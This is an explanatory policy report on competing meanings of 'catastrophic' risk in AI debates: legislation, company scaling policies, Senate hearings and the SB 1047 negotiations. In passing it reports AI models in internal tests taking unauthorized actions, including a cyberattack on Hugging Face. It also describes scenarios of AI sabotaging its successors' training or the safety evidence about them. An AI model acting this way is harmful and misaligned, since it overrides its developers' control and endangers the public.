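# What "catastrophic" means in AI policy, and how its meanings shape coalitions

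## Four meanings of catastrophe, and how wording could affect a coalition

In debates over artificial intelligence (AI) policy, legislators, AI companies and campaigners usually describe the harms they most want to prevent as "catastrophic". The word appears in state laws, federal bills and companies' published safety policies. People who use it often have different disasters in mind, which call for different laws.

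Two statements from September 2026 show how wide the gap can be. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, where he works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. After his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the industry's race to build more powerful systems, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). About a week later Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told a press conference that Congress could not impose a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress. A slowdown might therefore reduce the danger Hubinger described but, by Johnson's reasoning,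 would cost the United States its lead over China.

### The four meanings

Most warnings of catastrophe from AI fit one of four meanings, though a single speech or law can combine several.

| Meaning | What counts as catastrophe | Who suffers | Who or what causes it | Remedy that seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic-loss | Large financial damage, mass job loss or lost growth | Workers, firms, property owners | Employers who automate; faulty or misused systems | Income support, retraining, liability for damage |
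| National-defeat | A rival state, usually China, gaining a decisive lead in AI | The country and its allies | The rival government, and domestic rules that slow developers | Fewer rules at home, limits on what the rival can buy |
| Mass-casualty | Many deaths or injuries, usually from weapons or attacks that AI makes possible | The public | Terrorists, criminals or hostile states | Tests for dangerous skills, safeguards against misuse |
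| Loss-of-control | AI systems acting beyond human ability to direct or stop them, up to human extinction | Potentially everyone | The systems, and the developers who build them | Shutdown powers, outside testing, slower development |

Parliamentary debate about work illustrates the economic-loss meaning. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how politicians in 33 parliaments talk about AI and jobs, found that job displacement and income insecurity made up 53.1 percent of what they said about threats. Of what they said about opportunities, 37.8 percent concerned national competitiveness and innovation, and 34.9 percent concerned productivity, new jobs and relief from labor shortages. Economic worry can therefore lead to opposing policies, because a politician who fears unemployment may want to restrain automation while one who fears lost growth may want more of it.

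Johnson's remark is an example of the national-defeat meaning. It rests on the race argument, the claim that a rule on domestic developers would let China take the lead. The standard example of the mass-casualty meaning is an AI model that gives a would-be attacker expert help in making a biological weapon. Hubinger's warning belongs to the loss-of-control meaning, in which an AI system does something its makers cannot stop, even without an attacker.

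Some prominent concerns fall outside all four meanings. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts: one from an institute that expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to accelerate, and one from a research group concerned with present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. The institute calls for international controls or a halt, Andreessen treats regulation as the enemy, and the research group defends a community's right to refuse harmful systems. The paper uses one manifesto for each camp, so the positions it describes are purer than those most legislators hold.

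Laws mix the meanings more freely. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident in which a model helps with weapons, commits crimes without supervision or evades control. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The definition does not mention defeat by China, and mass unemployment would not obviously qualify, because lost wages are not property damage and layoffs seldom come from a single incident.

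### An older and much larger sense of the word

Before the current debate began, Congress defined global catastrophic risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The act defines existential risk separately, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Both definitions are in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The examples of global catastrophic threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies, but the definition does not name AI. A separate term, "catastrophic incident", covers extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in a particular area.

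The drafting history suggests that even this definition was open to bargaining. In earlier bill text from the U.S. Congress, a threat counted as catastrophic or existential only if it could significantly harm or destroy civilization worldwide, or cause human extinction. The enacted wording lowers the bar by also including threats that could destroy critical infrastructure or make it fail across a whole system.

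Two Republican senators, Rob Portman and John Cornyn, and two Democrats, Gary Peters and Margaret Hassan, sponsored the Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (LegiScan, 2022). It did not pass as a standalone bill, but Congress enacted it as part of that year's defense authorization act. It mainly requires the Department of Homeland Security to report every ten years, with expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. At the research organization RAND, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) produced an assessment under the act and kept its distinction between setting back civilization and ending the human species. The act shows that members of both parties could agree on very alarming language. But it put no duties on AI companies, so it is weak evidence that such language can help pass a measure that imposes burdens.

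Researchers have since used thresholds in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that gathered expert judgments in rounds, offered more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. That is 20,000 times the number of people in California's definition and 100 times the financial loss. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10 percent chance of reaching such an outcome between 2025 and 2030. Anyone who cites that finding to support a law with a 50-person threshold is using "catastrophic" for two quite different sizes of disaster.

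### Frames, coalitions and sixty votes

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some causes, victims and remedies stand out over others. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account in 1993. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes his definition, that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...". He listed four things a frame can do: define the problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Johnson's sentence does three of these. It presents a lost lead as the problem, a moratorium as what would cause it, and leaving the companies to regulate themselves as the remedy.

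A coalition is the people and groups who back the same measure, whether or not for the same reasons. A simple majority can pass a bill in the Senate, but ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, with budget legislation the main exception. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. When Roll Call asked about a possible committee session on AI legislation in September 2026, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, replied that the question was "do we get bipartisan agreement?" A frame that appeals to one party but repels the other is therefore of limited use for most federal AI bills, and sponsors have a reason to offer several justifications for the same text.

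Two more terms come up in almost every such bill. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's legislators set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It gives companies one national rule instead of many, but it can also remove state protections that Congress has not replaced.

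### Calling something a threat to survival

The best-developed theory of how alarming language changes politics is securitization theory, from international relations. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that securitization starts when someone with authority declares that a thing with a claim to survive, the "referent object", faces an existential threat. The speaker asks for emergency measures that normal procedure would not allow. This is only a "securitizing move" until it persuades an audience, which may be the public, other politicians or the military. If the audience agrees, the issue is no longer settled by ordinary bargaining and the emergency measures become legitimate.

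The theory describes how a claim of threat succeeds, whether or not the threat is as large as the speaker says. For example, *Key Concept* notes that road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorism does, yet governments used terrorism to justify wars and mass surveillance after 2001. The theory's founders generally preferred to bring issues back into normal politics. Some critics reply that certain dangers, such as climate change, deserve emergency treatment.

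Both September statements can be read as securitizing moves with different referent objects, humanity for Hubinger and American leadership for Johnson. Hubinger's fits the theory better, because a legal halt to AI training would be an emergency measure in the full sense, whereas Johnson invoked danger to keep the government from acting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how, once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, choices that had several legitimate answers become "binary questions of national survival". A legislator who wants a modest reporting rule then has to show that it will not make the United States lose the race, which is much harder than showing that it is useful.

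Audiences can reject warnings. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the case of American officials who present Europe's use of Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European firms that have invested in that hardware and had good experience with it may not accept the warning. By mid-September 2026, President Donald Trump had called the extinction warnings a "hoax", so they had failed to persuade one very important listener.

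Agreeing that AI is a threat does not determine what rules governments will write. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words occur near each other in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in the European Union's texts, with "robustness" and "reliability" in American ones, and with "stability" in Chinese ones. They conclude that securitization theory explains how AI got onto the security agenda better than it explains the regulations that followed. The American texts include President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so the pattern may not reflect the present administration's approach. The wider point probably holds, because officials who agree on a threat still write rules using their existing agencies and legal habits.

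### Three ways to test the effect of wording

Politicians clearly choose their words with care, but it is hard to show that the words change who votes for what. Three kinds of evidence help.

One test of whether wording matters is a measure that stays the same while its advocates change their reason for it. If new supporters then join, the new wording may be the reason. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. In September 2026 he described it mildly, as putting "a little more process" around checks the administration was already making. Cases where only the argument changes are rare, however, because sponsors usually rewrite the bill too. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, but both the wording and the substance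 had changed. SB 1047 required shutdown controls and barred the release of unreasonably risky models, while SB 53 was about transparency, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* notes. Comparing the two bills therefore can't show whether SB 53 was signed because it was better worded or because it was a weaker law.

People can also use one meaning to support opposite measures. Fear of defeat by China can justify lifting rules on American developers, and it can also justify export controls, which limit what American companies sell abroad. The loss-of-control meaning divides people too. In his resignation post, Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed at the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic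 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads the exchange as a trap in which nobody believes that stopping alone would help. When people cite the same catastrophe as a reason both to build and to quit, their choice depends on some other belief, in this case about what competitors will do.

Randomized experiments give the cleanest answer to a narrower question, whether wording changes support for a policy. Researchers show randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the policy and compare their support, so the wording is the only systematic difference. In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 percent did when it was described as letting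 400 die. *Prologue--Framing public life* cites the work as proof that equivalent scenarios can draw very different support.

Political frames are rarely equivalent in that way. *News framing* calls the disease experiment's notion of framing "rather narrow", because most real frames bring in different facts and values instead of restating the same number. "AI could kill everyone" and "China could win" are separate claims, and a voter may respond to them differently because one seems more likely to be true. Participants in an experiment also tend to hear a message once, without a rebuttal, whereas a senator soon hears the rebuttal, often from a donor.

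### What else could explain the votes

The most useful study for weighing wording against other causes is *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), which covers state legislatures before the present fight. It combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, conducted in 2021 and 2022, with case studies of how AI regulation passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It identifies four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which established policy area takes the issue in. Wording is therefore one trigger among several. Early AI bills often avoided all four, and sponsors sought the policy area with the friendliest politics, a tactic the authors call "subsystem shopping". Agreement narrowed later, as AI became attached to subjects the parties already fought over, lobbying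 grew more coordinated and proposals gained force. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted replied, and every bill in the case studies passed, so the study offers little evidence about why other bills failed.

Industry money is the most obvious rival explanation. AI Safety Newsletter attributes the SB 1047 veto to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. Its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, is not neutral, having campaigned for the bill through an affiliated group, but the account is plausible and explains the veto without reference to framing. If money decides, whether a bill becomes law should depend on how much it would cost companies, whatever its sponsors call the danger.

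Incidents could matter as much as wording. Before Hubinger's post, models in internal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan writes that these events "spooked the industry". If support rises after an incident and people had already been using the same slogans for years, the incident explains more of the rise than the slogans do.

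Party control matters earlier in the process because leaders decide which bills get a vote, so even a bill with the support of 60 senators could fail to reach the floor. In September 2026, Johnson and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, held that power, and the president, a member of their party, opposed new restrictions.

Preempting state laws can split people who agree about the danger. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill that year that would make large developers publish plans covering "catastrophic risk" and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reported that the override had made the bill unpopular with some AI safety advocates and some Democrats, who might otherwise welcome a federal law on catastrophic risk.

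## 2023: extinction warnings reach Congress, and companies put numbers on catastrophe

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed it.

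The letter appealed to more than one meaning of catastrophe. It asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humans, or "risk loss of control of our civilization". Besides the pause, it called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Someone worried about unemployment could sign it alongside someone worried about extinction. The letter called the race between laboratories dangerous and did not mention China.

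The subject reached the Senate eight weeks later, on May 16, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had job loss in mind, since that was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". He apparently didn't notice that this turned a warning about human survival into one about employment.

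Altman accepted the focus on jobs, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and predicted that it would automate some jobs and create better ones. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", which "could happen in a lot of different ways". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Altman "mostly avoided specifics".

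Altman was more specific about his proposal than about the harm he feared. He suggested that the government might license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) has sections on privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. The Hill noted that Republicans and Democrats asked largely similar questions, on subjects from intellectual property to jobs. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, then asked about models that could predict and sway voters. Both parties clearly wanted regulation, but they had no bill in front of them, and senators risk little by agreeing that they are worried.

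Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that no leader of Meta had signed.

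This statement named one harm, proposed no remedy, and left open whether the danger came from people misusing AI or from AI systems themselves. That helps explain why Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Altman could all sign it. Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter, and Altman ran the company whose model the letter had used as its limit on training, but the new statement committed nobody to stop training. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much more specific request: a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The institute lists more than 134,000 signatories.

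### Six hearings and "AI nationalism"

The May hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed all six, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia or the media. She then marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos on which beliefs about AI the participants seemed to share.

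Industry witnesses often expressed three such beliefs, and senators took them up. The first two were that AI would bring enormous benefits and that its development was inevitable. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that advances the country's culture, values and interests. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged the senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, cautioned against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said China wanted AI to reinforce its Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy.

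Leach argues that these beliefs made other ways of governing AI look infeasible or even anti-American. The belief in inevitability did this most directly. At the second hearing, where Bengio and Russell testified, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. He thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and accepted much of the extinction warning, but he still dismissed the pause that some of the people giving the warning had proposed.

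"AI nationalism" is broader than the race argument, though, and not all of Leach's examples support that argument. Dally's remark comes close to saying that rules could make the United States lose its lead. Coons's remark is about the values built into AI, and a senator could cite it in favor of more regulation. Leach also includes Altman's plea that new laws should not hold back small companies and open-source developers, although the passage she quotes does not mention the United States.

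The study has other weaknesses. Leach coded the passages alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would sort them the same way. She looked for beliefs that favored the industry and gives representative quotations instead of counts, so the paper can't show how common each theme was. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her table lists 21 witnesses, only eight of whom have the technology industry as their sole category. The paper is still good evidence that talk of an American lead was circulating in 2023, before it became the main argument against safety rules, and that Democrats joined in. But every senator she quotes is a Democrat, so it can't show whether Republicans talked differently. It also can't show whether any of the talk changed a vote.

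### The wording at Bletchley

Governments adopted their own version of the warning in November 2023, when Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part, along with the European Union. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), says there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models.

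"Deliberate" covers the mass-casualty meaning, and the declaration names biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of special concern. "Unintentional" covers loss of control, which the text describes as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration does not use the word "extinction" or give a number of deaths. It also omits the fear of a rival power winning the race, which the American and Chinese governments could hardly have put in a joint text. The governments promised to build shared scientific evidence and develop risk-based policies, while accepting that national approaches might differ. As with the 2022 American act on global catastrophic risk, alarming language attracted a wide coalition when it came with few obligations.

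### From a word to a number

Companies needed more precision because they had begun to promise specific actions. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out "AI Safety Levels" loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stricter security and testing than the one below. The company promised to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities grew faster than its safeguards improved. Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

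OpenAI followed on December 6, when Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness, described its work on catastrophic risk to a Senate forum in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023). Twelve days later, the company released a 27-page framework for scoring the risk of its most advanced models in several categories. "We really need to have science," Mądry said in Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

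The companies' definitions, and California's, now differ widely:

| Document | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage |
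| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No number | No number |

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explained that the company had deliberately set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic has dropped its numbers. A footnote in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives catastrophic risk a "plain meaning" that covers the worst harms advanced AI could do, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic handles the thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so it uses the term in one sense for its own policy and in another for California law.

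According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, company frameworks like these served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California's legislators borrowed the use of numerical thresholds but set them lower. OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars in economic damage is at least 200 times SB 53's $1 billion. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but would fall short of OpenAI's "severe harm" unless it also did enormous economic damage.

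### What deaths and dollars leave out

A count of deaths works well for the mass-casualty meaning, where the harm is the deaths themselves. It fits loss of control badly, because people could lose control of an AI system well before anyone is hurt. For example, Anthropic's 2026 policy describes how AI systems that a company relies on heavily might sabotage its work, for instance by manipulating how the company trains their successors or the evidence it uses to judge their safety. The result would be "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The sabotage itself would kill no one, and the death toll might stay at zero for years.

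Anthropic's first policy partly avoided this problem by tying safeguards to test results instead of deaths. A model that succeeded in half of its attempts at a set of tasks designed to detect early signs of self-replication would move up to the next safety level, whether or not it had harmed anyone. The company used a death toll to define the catastrophe it feared, but used the tests to decide when to act. A law or policy that borrows only the definition would apply too late.

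Numerical thresholds also don't distinguish between the disasters that exceed them. Five thousand deaths and the end of humanity both qualify as "thousands of deaths", although only the first would leave survivors who could pass a better law. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that the worst cases "could be significantly worse" than its examples. The same footnote excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which the company considered important but beyond the scope of the policy. One example would be people gradually handing over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back, since no single model would have directly caused the damage.

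Still, defining catastrophe with numbers has advantages. A legislator who considers an AI takeover to be science fiction can vote for a rule about biological weapons that kill thousands, so a numerical threshold can unite people who disagree about what would cause a catastrophe. It also gives outsiders something to check, unlike the non-numerical definition in Anthropic's current policy. That definition comes closer to what people worried about loss of control fear, but it would be hard to say whether, for example, a cyberattack costing $300 billion amounts to a "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

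Anthropic's definition now describes a larger disaster, but the company promises less than it used to. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the second list unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

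### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Many researchers thought the discussion was about the wrong danger. Even before the 2023 letters, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from pressing problems. In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They also wrote that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk "are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that disputes the editorial. Critics usually add that such talk benefits AI companies, since it makes their products sound powerful and directs regulators toward systems that do not exist yet.

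Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most careful reconstruction of this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They identify four effects that critics attribute to extinction talk: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer the discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

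They accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophe. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

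Their reply about executives is weaker. They say that technology executives dominate because of the power and resources they already have, and that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the risks of their products instead of exaggerating them. But even if existing power explains who gets invited to testify, extinction talk can still shape what they discuss. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute, though that does not make its reasoning wrong.

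*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three survey experiments during 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In two of the experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

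The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third study.

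Judging by the experiments, reading about extinction probably doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or misinformation. The experiments provide little evidence about institutions, which have limited budgets and committee time even if individuals can worry about several things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

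The Senate hearings offer a small piece of evidence on that question. After the extinction statement, the subcommittee devoted one of its remaining five hearings to journalism and another to election deepfakes, both present concerns. Leach finds that the participants neglected current harms, such as environmental damage and discrimination. But she blames beliefs about benefits, inevitability and national interest, and does not include fear of extinction among them. In these hearings, at least, optimism seems to have been a greater distraction from current harms than fear of extinction.

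The charge that extinction talk serves the companies is truer of some than of others. A licensing system like the one Altman proposed could favor OpenAI, because a rich company can afford to comply more easily than a start-up, although he told the senators that he did not want to hold back smaller firms. Meta saw no such advantage. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of speculative predictions, as Swoboda and colleagues note. Focusing on the present can also serve a company. At the same hearing as Altman, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked Congress to write rules for specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself", which would have left developers free to train larger models without a license.

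## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the dispute over "critical harm"

The companies had set their thresholds in voluntary policies that they could rewrite. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have made similar promises legally binding on the largest developers. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. The legislature passed it in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29.

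The bill applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also applied to versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. In June 2024 legislative staff estimated that the 10^26 threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train any existing model, which meant the bill would cover only future models.

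### The four clauses

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines "critical harm" as any of four things that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, causes or "materially enables":

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the model either carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
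- A model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence.
- Other grave harms to public safety and security occur that are of comparable severity.

The first two clauses fit the mass-casualty meaning. The third comes closest to loss of control, but it would also cover an enormous fraud committed by an AI agent because its owner had left it running unattended. Financial damage counts only when it results from an attack, a crime, or something comparably grave, so mass layoffs would not qualify. The definition does not mention defeat by China.

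The bill does not specify how many deaths count as "mass casualties". Its $500 million damage threshold was far below the hundreds of billions in the companies' own policies, yet the Future of Life Institute thought it too high. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) quotes the institute calling the figure "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in a laboratory test. The institute wanted developers to guard against AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure regardless of the likely cost, but Wiener kept the threshold.

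Deciding which harms to attribute to a model was just as difficult. Early versions counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee pointed out that the law might then not cover a robot that stabbed many people, because its maker could have done the same just as easily with a knife. The final text instead excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm to which the model made no material contribution.

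### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and tampering, publish a safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer would have had to describe in the protocol when it would do this, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

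Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to prevent the harm. The strictest clause would have banned release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. From 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly independent audit.

Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. One kind of incident was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The rule would have applied before anyone was hurt, which avoided a weakness of defining catastrophe by deaths and financial damage.

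The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty could be up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, in addition to damages. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety protocol with those of its rivals. Liability therefore depended on how carefully the developer had behaved, not only on whether its model was involved in a disaster.

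### Ten rounds of amendments

The legislature amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Readers can see the main changes by comparing the Senate committee's April analysis, the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), and the final text.

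| | April | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central question | Does the model have a "hazardous capability"? | Could it cause or enable a critical harm? | Could it cause or materially enable a critical harm? |
| Harm by a model acting on its own | $500 million of damage through criminal conduct | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage through a serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage through a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
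| Standard for developers | Certify, under penalty of perjury, whether the model can be called safe | Give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Take "reasonable care" |
| Shutdown must cover | All copies and derivatives | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only what the developer controls |
| Overseer | A new Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board and no division |
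| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Required from 2028 | Required from 2026 |

The harms stayed much the same, but most of the duties became lighter. The change to the shutdown rule addressed a concern among developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, that they would have to shut down copies they no longer controlled. The April version had also barred developers from starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, "or the covered model itself", would use its dangerous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The final text applied this ban only to use and release, so the bill lost the provision that most directly addressed loss of control.

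The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) argued early on that the bill set developers an impossible task, because they would have to judge a model's safety before training it but could not test it until they had trained it. Senate staff replied that developers only had to decide whether they could make such a judgment, and if they could not, they could still go ahead with safeguards. In June the Assembly committee responded to the complaint by removing the procedure altogether.

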